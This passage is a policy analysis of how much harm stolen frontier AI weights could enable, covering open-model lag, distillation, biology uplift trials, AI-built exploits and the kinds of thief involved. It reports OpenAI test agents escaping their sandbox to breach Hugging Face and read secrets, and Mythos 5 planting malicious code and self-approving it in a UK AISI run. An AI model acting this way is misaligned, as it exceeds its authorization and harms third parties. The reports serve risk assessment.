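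The Mythos 5 figures come from eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The first row shows no lag for the free model, but the last shows that Mythos 5 could build nearly twice as many attacks in the same time.

Other testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in September, according to Fasano and colleagues. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it was more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

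Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts the model around seven months ahead of the trend. UK AISI warned in July that the lag it had measured was no guide to whether open models would repeat such a jump. Less than five months after the announcement, the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's ExploitBench score, although Z.ai's tests seem to produce slightly higher scores than CAISI's (24.4% against 21.4% for GLM-5.2).

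A criminal who stole Mythos Preview in April would thus have had a large advantage over people using downloadable models through most of the summer, and a small one after that. Closed models had also improved by August, so anyone who stole Mythos 5 would again have been well ahead.

### Distillation, a way to catch up without theft

Distillation may be part of the reason why open models catch up so fast. The developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to find those answers probable. For an answer of n tokens, training lowers this number:

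loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the probability that the weaker model being trained gave to the i-th token of the stronger model's answer. The loss is the logarithm of the perplexity that a thief could use to check a rebuilt copy. When the loss is low, the weaker model would have written a similar answer by itself.

This costs little compared with research. Assuming 1,000 tokens per answer, buying as many exchanges as MiniMax allegedly took from Claude would cost $195,000 at Moonshot's price for Kimi K3, and under $1 million at five times that price.

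A laboratory could distil a stronger model better if it had the stolen weights. A customer sees only the tokens the model wrote, and the developer may hide or shorten the model's reasoning. Someone running the weights can read all the reasoning and the probability of every token the model might have written instead, so each answer gives more information for training. Theft would therefore help a laboratory that already distils, but the laboratory could get a good part of the benefit by paying for access under false names.

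On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks in July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

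An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation's role is hard to judge in Z.ai's case. The security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and Z.ai did not comment. But Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking mostly by having the model practice on tasks the company had built, which does not require anyone else's answers.

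If the American official is right, closed developers would make a stolen copy of their weights more useful each time they successfully blocked distillation, because the free models would slow down and the gap would lengthen. If the other account is right, blocking distillation would change the gap only a little.

Distillation also has a limit that theft does not. It works only on a model that somebody outside the company can question.

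### Models that the developer has not released

All the lags above are measured from a closed model's release, but its developer has the model earlier, and a thief could too. Tech Jacks Solutions, commenting on Epoch AI's figure of four months, argues that the true lag may be six or eight months or more, because open models should be compared with what laboratories have built rather than what they have published. This estimate is an inference, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the lag is longer when counted this way.

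The clearest known case of a withheld model is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from commercial release and gave to selected organisations for defensive work under Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The gap between private and public models has probably grown since then. Axios reported on 24 November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. It also reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and that staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only.

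The thief's usable lead over people with free models is:

lead = A + G − S

A is the time from the theft to the model's release, and is negative if the theft comes after the release. G is the time from release until a free model catches up, and S is the time the thief needs to get the copy working. The table shows the results in months. The one-month set-up time and the three months between theft and release are guesses. The four-month lag is Epoch AI's average, and eight months is near the top of the published range.

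| What the thief takes, and when | A | G | S | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public model, three months after release | −3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| A public model, on the day of release | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| An unreleased model, three months before release | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| The same, if free models take eight months | 3 | 8 | 1 | 10 |

By this estimate, someone who steals the model behind an established public service may gain nothing, since free models could catch up by the time the copy works. A thief gains more by stealing a model before its release, and this timing matters more than exactly how far free models lag. That is a problem for developers because they also know least about what a model can do before they release it.

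The formula leaves out some things that could change the answer. If the developer never releases the model, G has no starting point. Free models would then have to reach the same level without learning from its answers, which would probably take longer. Another developer may soon reach that level anyway. Within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good at hacking. It completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5, but with safeguards that a thief would not face.

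An unreleased model may also be only slightly better than the released one. Anthropic says the model it kept back in August was a smaller step than Mythos had been. The lead would then be long in months, but the added capability would hardly matter.

### What a few months are worth

Defenders have already had some practice using a lead. In the five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the organisations in Project Glasswing used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Z.ai published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects when it announced GLM-5.3. After a flaw is found, the software's maker still has to fix it and every user has to install the fix.

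The value of this head start depends on criminals not having the same model. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview in the first week and got it working in a month, defenders would have lost most of their five months. The thief and the defenders would have been searching the same programs for the same flaws, and the thief would have needed only one that nobody had fixed yet. Comparing what the thief can do with and without the weights leaves out this harm to defenders.

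Models anyone can download also help defenders, sometimes more than closed models do. Axios reported that after a breach involving OpenAI's models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards made American frontier models refuse to help.

A stolen model's lead of a few months over free ones probably matters little to most criminals. Saxe argues that no single task holds back the criminal economy, and that a private agent good enough to help with many tasks could transform it. If so, a free model that can manage an ordinary break-in gives criminals most of the benefit. A stolen model would help them more with harder work, such as running their own code on a victim's machine through a flaw in Chrome's engine. Kimi K3 never managed that with any of ExploitBench's 41 known flaws, though GLM-5.3 has since scored much closer to the closed models.

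A government's intelligence service, by contrast, can keep benefiting from a stolen model after free models have caught up. If it uses the model to enter a network in the second month, it may still have access a year later, and it keeps any documents it has copied. Even a three-month lead could therefore be valuable to a service that already has a list of targets and people ready to work on them.

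Research is the other use where a lead can grow. Suppose, as in Banerjee's example, that an unreleased model makes AI research five times as fast, and suppose the best free model makes it three times as fast. Over a six-month lead, a laboratory with the stolen model would do research that would take 30 months without AI, and one with the free model would do 18 months' worth. The theft would therefore gain 12 months of research, or less if the laboratory lacked the chips to run its experiments. Comparing the stolen model with no AI would double the apparent gain to 24 months.

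These estimates all assume that open developers will keep publishing their best models, which is less certain than it was. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and in August, according to Axios, the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. If publication stopped, the models already online would remain available, but the gap between them and frontier models would grow by a month every month, and a stolen frontier model would become steadily more valuable.

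## From a running model to real harm

If a thief has a strong model running and has removed its refusals, whether anyone can do damage they could not do before depends on the kind of attack. A computer break-in happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry out most of it and check after each step whether it worked. To make a biological weapon, a person has to get hold of materials and do delicate work by hand, and the model can only give advice.

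### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest public test of AI help with laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The participants worked in a laboratory for four hours each weekday over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks, which used a harmless virus, together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence.

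The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that also contained irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

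The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured the AI group slightly. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, about six days sooner, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, and the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

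The trial turned out to be too small to settle the question. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish, but the tasks were much harder for novices than they expected. Because so few participants finished, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of finishing.

Bad answers may be one reason the models did not help more. The participants' records show that in the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but its requests were right about as often. Novices may not know enough to notice a bad answer or ask a better question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handwork is easier to learn by watching somebody do it. People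 who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

### What the trial can show about a stolen model

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and a thief would presumably take a newer one. Better models seem likely to fix some of the failures, such as analytical errors that produced wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues mention newer systems for biology that make far fewer of these errors. Other difficulties, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, depend less on how good the model is.

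Like thieves running stolen weights, the participants used models without safety classifiers. But their work was easier than a real attacker's would be, because they had a fully equipped laboratory with the materials already there, and the researchers had simplified the DNA task and separated the steps. Hong and colleagues warn that success in these tasks does not mean a participant could set up a laboratory or finish a whole project. They also advise against treating the result as a worst case, because a more practised user, or one with better tools around the model, might get more help from the model.

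The trial also did not test a free model, which a thief could use instead of a stolen one. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found one such model, GLM-5.2, only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on biology tasks. To measure what theft adds, a trial would need a third group using the best free model. The difference between that group and the one using the stolen model would probably be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI.

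### Anthropic's trials and thresholds

Anthropic got a more worrying result from a different kind of trial, which it ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It asked people to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic then activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which combine tighter security for the weights with stricter screening of requests. It was still uncertain whether the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them, according to gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk*.

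This does not contradict the later trial, because Anthropic graded written plans, while Hong and colleagues graded laboratory samples. A model can greatly improve a novice's plan without making the novice able to carry it out. Anthropic's design gives better evidence about a thief who already has laboratory skills but lacks knowledge, or who can hire someone with the skills. It gives little evidence about a person working alone with no laboratory experience.

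Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means a model can help people make existing weapons. CB-2 concerns new ones, and the *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of the company's evidence on Mythos 5.1, describes it as the point where a model could replace the very specialised expertise that a well-resourced team needs to design and use a novel weapon. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It also judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, and in November it said the same of Mythos 5.2.

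The November judgement is about novel weapons, so it does not show that a stolen copy of Mythos 5.2 would be harmless in biology. For known weapons, Anthropic relies on protections that include classifiers, which would not come with the stolen weights. Anthropic applies those protections as a precaution, however, and this does not prove that the model could get a novice through the laboratory work.

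The judgement about novel weapons is also less certain than a verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" suggests. According to the outside review, the assessment depends heavily on evaluations that people have to run, and Anthropic had added no new automated test for CB-2 since May. gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement push the verdict towards "not crossed", because a missing test cannot show that the line was crossed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in advance.

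### Turning security fixes into attacks

The evidence on hacking is more direct, because researchers can let a model attack real software. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that Epoch AI ran on the Firefox browser with the downloadable model GLM-5.3.

They exploited what security people call the patch gap. Mozilla publishes the code that fixes a flaw in Firefox before the fix reaches users in the next version. Anyone who reads the new code can work out the flaw in the version people are still running. This used to take a specialist a lot of time, so few attackers could do it.

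The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each Firefox version came out, and up to 48 hours to attack that version. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its attack was a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to open the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Firefox now ships a new version about every week, so an attack ready within 12 to 48 hours of a release would work for five days or more before the next version.

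In its attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 had to combine the published flaw with a second, unpublished one because the browser's other protections still held. Mozilla fixed the second flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make the next such attack harder.

Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The whole Firefox project, including preliminary tests and building an offline copy of the environment, cost more than $100,000, or at least $17,000 for each of the six versions. The lower figure is a better guide for somebody who keeps attacking Firefox, and the higher one for somebody starting out. Either is small for an organised criminal group. The experiment left out getting people to visit the page, which an attacker would also have to do.

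GLM-5.3 failed against Google Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on that attempt too. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger model might succeed. A stolen model could help attackers here, since the best closed models are well ahead of free ones at attacking Chrome's JavaScript engine.

Windows may be another such case, because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 security fixes for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. The model used them to build eight complete attacks, each of which gave an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. Ament and colleagues had not tried this with free models. Until somebody does, it is unclear how much of the advantage belongs to closed models.

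### Break-ins by agents

Besides finding a way in, an attacker has to choose a target, move through its network, find what is valuable and take it out without getting caught. In two well-documented cases, AI agents did most of this against real organisations.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the earlier one. In September 2025 the company detected a group, which it attributes to the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group had built a program that divided each attack into small technical jobs that each looked innocent, and handed them to many copies of Claude. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

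Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as starting an attack or using stolen passwords. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an attack that used it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours searching a company's database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding which data to take.

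The campaign succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets. Claude often exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. They relied mostly on freely available security tools, and Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups could now run attacks on this scale. That may be true, but this case is weak evidence for it because the group was experienced and well funded. AI let the group work faster and attack many targets at once.

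Anthropic noticed the unusual activity and banned the group's accounts over the next ten days. This was the group's biggest setback, and a stolen copy of the model would have prevented it.

In the other case, which involved no criminals, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. They reached the internet through a flaw in a common software tool that the tool's maker did not know about. According to OpenAI's technical report, which Axios covered in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

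OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete hacking tests. The breach is better evidence of the models' ability than the espionage campaign, because no skilled operator was guiding the agents towards Hugging Face. The main driver was an internal OpenAI research model, the kind that outsiders could have obtained only by theft. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

But the agents used OpenAI's computing power and harness, and a thief would have to supply both. The agents also went no further than gaining access. To do damage, someone would still have had to turn those credentials into a ransom, an outage or a useful secret. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier and decided not to stop the test, so the agents had more time than an intruder could count on.

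### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites, became an unplanned test of how quickly a dangerous flaw leads to damage when many people have strong AI. Security researchers had found several PHP bugs in 2024 that seemed impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks on two of them, as Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. The PHP Foundation published fixes on 21 October, and people began to call the flaws PHP2Shell.

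Amazon found attempts to exploit the PHP bug going back to 17 October, before the announcement, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). By the day after the announcement, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says* that officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said none had worked, and that Japanese banks went offline during the alarm.

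By the afternoon of 26 October there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher at Perplexity, an AI search company, had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoy servers set up to be easy to attack. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a running count from another network of decoys, listed 209,276 attempts by 28 October. Two had succeeded, or about one in 100,000, both from the same address. Many of the attempts, though, were probably crude copies of code that could never have worked.

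The experts Greig spoke to thought most of the published attacks worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Real servers differ in their settings, memory and number of simultaneous requests, and an attack that works on one may crash another. But the security company Trail of Bits said it had a reliable attack that worked on ordinary servers under load, which it did not release.

So AI helped turn a neglected bug into a danger for most of the web. Yet there was no known mass attack in the first week, when a fix was available and much of the security industry was spending heavily on AI to study the flaws. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was still asking in December whether it had been a real emergency or an overreaction. The lack of reports is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies don't always notice or disclose break-ins. We also can't infer much from it about a careful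 attack on a single target, which is what a spy would want.

### The bottleneck argument

Sceptics can cite the failed PHP attacks and the laboratory trial as examples of how having a capable model is not the same as having power. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, make the general case in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a technology changes the world only as fast as people and institutions can put it to use, which is much slower than the technology itself improves. They want most of the defence against misuse to sit outside the model. An email filter, for example, can stop a phishing message whoever or whatever wrote it.

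On this view, a thief with a perfect copy of a model still lacks most of what an attack needs. A biological attack also requires materials, a laboratory, hands-on skill and a way to cause harm with the result. Hacking requires a worthwhile target, a way to make money from the break-in, and defenders who fail to notice. Stealing a model also doesn't give the thief contacts in the criminal economy behind hacking, which Saxe describes as including people who sell access to networks, move payments and trade in tools.

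A standard formula from computing puts a limit on what AI can add when it speeds up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Here s is the share of the work that the AI does, and k is how many times faster it does that share. In the espionage campaign, s was between 0.8 and 0.9. Even if Claude had worked infinitely fast, the whole operation could have run only five to ten times faster, because people still had to do the rest.

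For biology, the chances of getting past each bottleneck multiply. In an invented example, a group has a 5% chance of succeeding at the laboratory work, a 10% chance of getting the materials and equipment, and a 10% chance of then causing mass harm. Its overall chance is 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If a model makes the laboratory work 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance rises to 0.07%, an increase of one in 5,000.

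People who worry about theft can accept this arithmetic. The bottlenecks make the added risk small but do not eliminate it, and the model raises the total risk by 40% however unlikely the other steps are to succeed. A risk of one in 5,000 may still be too high for an attack that could kill millions. The disagreement is then about how likely those other steps are to succeed, which neither biology experiment measured. A sceptic can reasonably say that nobody should assume the chances are high.

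### How much skill an attacker still needs

The strongest reply to the bottleneck argument is that skill, one of the bottlenecks, is quickly becoming less of a constraint. In hacking, this change is visible over one year in a single browser.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. It was much worse at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000 in total, it built a working attack only twice, and both worked only because the researchers had switched off some of the browser's protections. Ben Asher and colleagues wrote that this gave defenders an advantage that was unlikely to last very long. About seven months later, a free model was defeating real Firefox releases with their protections on.

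Some of the improvement between the two tests comes from higher spending, since Anthropic spent $20 or less on each attempt and Epoch AI spent about $1,000 on each success. Epoch AI's researchers also did the preparatory work themselves. But $1,000 is less than a skilled specialist would charge for a few days, and raising money is easier than recruiting specialists.

Anthropic said in April that its engineers, including some with no formal security training, could ask Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and have "a complete, working exploit" the next morning, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point*. Travis Lanham of the security company Armadin told Axios that GLM-5.2 could move through a network and combine flaws the way an elite human attacker would. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to the blogger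 jyn.

jyn takes this furthest, arguing that people can now play a negligible part in attacks and that anybody with some savings could run one after another on a computer at home. The post was about GLM 5.3-flash, a smaller and cheaper version of GLM-5.3, which runs on hardware costing roughly $5,000 to $15,000. jyn admits that getting from an instruction to a finished attack might still take a lot of human work, and expects this to be temporary. The PHP episode supports the admission. Trail of Bits had experts and got a reliable attack, while a great many others with access to good models apparently did not.

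The speed-up formula also makes the sceptic's case look somewhat stronger than it is, because a human share of 10 or 20% can shrink. In Anthropic's example of building an attack, the operator needed at most ten minutes, and at that rate one person could review 48 attacks in an eight-hour day. For that part of the work, the main constraints are already the number of worthwhile targets and the quality of their defences, rather than the operator's skill.

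Defenders are therefore the most important bottleneck for hackers, and they have AI too. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told TechCrunch that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. jyn similarly notes that AI can now write fixes cheaply, but somebody still has to install them. Some critical systems need a person on site or a slow, staged update to avoid an interruption. A fix for a newer version of Windows Server doesn't help a power company that still runs the 2012 version.

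PHP was in some ways an easy case for defenders, because the flaws were well known, the fix was ready and governments were telling everyone to install it. Defenders would have none of these advantages against an attacker who used a stolen model to find a flaw that nobody else knew about. Project Glasswing's thousands of discoveries suggest that many such flaws exist.

The reply is weaker in biology, where nothing yet resembles the change in Firefox between March and October. Better models will probably make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and practised users will get more out of them. Hong and colleagues also note that their trial does not cover models connected to automated laboratory equipment, which could replace some of the manual work. But a thief would have to obtain that equipment or pay a company that has it, and either would expose the work to other people.

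## Which obstacles stop which thieves

A terrorist group would struggle to obtain an automated laboratory in secret, but a government may already own one. Most of the other obstacles also depend on who the thief is.

| Thief | Where the plan is most likely to fail | What the thief could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | The stolen model may do little that a free one can't | Attack well-defended companies with no account to lose |
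| Terrorist group | Laboratory work, materials and delivery | Get private advice for as long as it wants |
| Activist or insider who publishes the weights | Other people may lack the code to run them | Give everyone else in this table a copy |
| State short of chips | It can't run enough copies to catch up in AI | Spy on many more targets at once |
| State with many chips | Its experiments still need chips, and the model ages | Speed up its own AI research |

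Real thieves may not fit one row. A gang can work for a government, and a spy agency can sell what it takes.

### Criminals and terrorists

A gang that breaks into companies for money can probably pay for the chips and remove the model's refusals, but it may have little reason to steal a model. Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals, according to CyberScoop. Its examples included Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for attack code, and break-ins by people linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters. All of them used Claude, and Anthropic says it disrupted each operation.

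A private copy of a model would be better for a thief than an account, since nobody can switch off the copy, but access is easier to steal than weights. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic got hold of a key to its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The key gave them about two weeks' access to models including Mythos Preview, which few outsiders could use at the time, and they needed no chips or engineers. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it.

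A gang running an unprotected copy might also cause damage it had not planned. In July, UK AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models, turning off their normal safeguards and giving them internet access. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 picked the wrong target, tried to hide malicious code in an open-source project, and used a second account to approve its own change.

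Terrorists who want a biological weapon would get more from a private copy of the model than from a stolen access key. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so lasting access would help them a lot. They would still have to do the practical work. In Anthropic's trial of written attack plans, every participant made critical errors.

Groups that already have skilled people may gain most from stolen weights. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, gives the example of a well-resourced team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top universities, but few terrorist groups have that kind of money and staff.

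There is also some accidental evidence about how often people misuse a model when one of its main safeguards is missing. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that block dangerous biology answers were off for about 50,000 people whom outside firms had hired to give Anthropic feedback on its models. ai.rud.is reports that they had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. This suggests that very few ordinary people with such access try to build a weapon, but it is much weaker evidence about people who would steal a model for that purpose.

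### A thief who publishes the weights

If a thief publishes the weights, people who could not have stolen them could use them to do harm. Someone able to do the laboratory work for a biological weapon is unlikely to be able to break into Anthropic as well, but once the weights are online, that person needs only a way to run them. One capable leaker can do the engineering and remove the model's refusals for everyone.

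When everyone has the model, the number of possible attackers matters as much as the skill of each one, and a risk that looks negligible for one group may not be negligible overall. The formula for repeated break-in attempts applies here too, with groups in place of attempts. In the invented biology example, the model raised a single group's chance of success by one in 5,000. With 200 such groups, the chance that it enables at least one of them to succeed would be about one in 25. There may be far fewer than 200 groups, and the chance for each should be smaller if they could have used a good free model instead.

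Few thieves would want to publish the weights. A government has diplomatic reasons not to, and activists, as Banerjee says, are very unlikely to get them. An insider who publishes is easier to imagine. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that if a company were 98% sure of each of 50 employees who could read the weights, the chance that none would leak them would be only about 36% (0.98^50). But the 98% is an illustration, and Nevo was counting people who act because of bribes or threats, most of whom would give the weights to one buyer rather than post them.

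An insider is also more likely than an outside hacker to have the code. If the weights of an unusual model were posted without the code, most people might be unable to use them for a while. The companies and software projects that had Kimi K3 ready on its first day would probably refuse to work on a model known to be stolen. LLaMA's users managed without such help, but LLaMA was small and conventional.

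### Who would host it

Distributing the file would be easy. Files the size of Kimi K3's take about three and a half hours to download at one gigabit per second. With peer-to-peer sharing, downloaders also pass pieces of the file to others, so there is no central copy to delete. RAND, referring to the Meta and Mistral models, counted at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, as irreversible.

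Running the model for other people is harder to hide. A developer could identify its model with a secret passphrase, and a reputable cloud company would then presumably shut the service down. An underground host could still cover its costs. The cheapest server that can hold Kimi K3 costs $27,800 a month and has room for about 300 sessions, so 300 subscribers would each pay about $93 a month. If a tenth of them were using it at any moment and the server produced 700 tokens a second in total, each active user would get about 23 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

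Police could trace an underground host's payments or machines, and a host that closes after two weeks would help little with a project that takes months. Anthropic makes a similar argument about ways around its classifiers that work only briefly. A careful attacker could avoid the problem by occasionally renting their own server. At vLLM's measured speed for a single user, fifty answers of 5,000 tokens take under 40 minutes and cost about $24, plus the time to load the model. An underground host therefore matters mainly to people who can't set up a server themselves.

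If a thief published the weights, defenders would also get the model, and they would know that attackers had it, unlike after a secret theft. Rival laboratories and governments would get it for free. A second thief would then gain very little by stealing a similar model, because the best free model would be about as good.

### States short of chips

A government such as Russia's would have trouble using a stolen model to catch up in AI, because it lacks the chips to run enough copies and test their ideas. Espionage would take much less computing power. Even by the highest of the earlier estimates, running 300 hacking agents nonstop for a year would cost $2.7 million. That is less than 1% of the $400 million to $800 million that North Korea puts into cyber operations, according to an estimate cited by RAND. The 64 chips would have to come from smugglers or from a cloud company that didn't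 know who its customer was.

The SolarWinds intruders planted hidden access in 18,000 organisations but attacked only a little over 200 of them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that people controlled every one of those attacks by hand. An intelligence service with several hundred AI agents could look through many more of the others. Some of those were probably not worth the trouble, and free models could now do part of the work, so the gain would be smaller than it first appears.

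Domestic surveillance is also within reach, at around 600 chips by the earlier estimate.

A state in this position might gain more by selling the weights to a country that has the chips. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would buy them, which leaves few potential buyers, though the state needs only one.

### States with many chips

None of the first three links is much of an obstacle for a country like China, but how much such a country would gain from stolen weights is disputed.

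Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, and some other analysts think a country's total compute matters more than whether its best model matches the leader's. Chips determine how many people and agents a country can serve and how many experiments its researchers can run. A stolen model adds no chips, doesn't contain the methods used to make it, and becomes more outdated every month.

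Chinese companies can also learn from American models more cheaply, by distillation. Anthropic has tried to make that harder by showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning and by shortening the notes the model writes between steps. In a test, base models trained on the altered answers improved clearly less in coding and hacking than they would have with unaltered answers, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic describes the defences as "not yet highly robust". According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the other ways of getting at its models.

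The best-known argument for the opposite view is *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional but detailed forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In it, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. An American company has kept this model to itself because it triples the speed at which the company improves its methods. China is short of compute, so it needs the help more than the company does. The Chinese leadership had earlier considered stealing a weaker model, but worried that the company would then tighten its security. Banerjee also raises the possibility that a thief may get only one chance, but suspects that security is hard enough for there to be many.

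Anthropic's evidence since then is mixed. Its February 2026 risk report described a survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6. The median reported productivity gain was 100%, with answers ranging from 30% to 700%, but none of the staff thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic's best estimate, held with low confidence, was that AI had been improving at a fairly steady rate for about a year, so the reported gains had not clearly sped up progress.

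Axios reported that by August Anthropic was seeing signs that its models were better at research. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores for the company's unreleased "Model 2". On a general index, the model was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not try to give it many general skills. A laboratory that stole such a model could therefore gain more than the model's general scores suggest.

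Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals Agent-2 at about that time.

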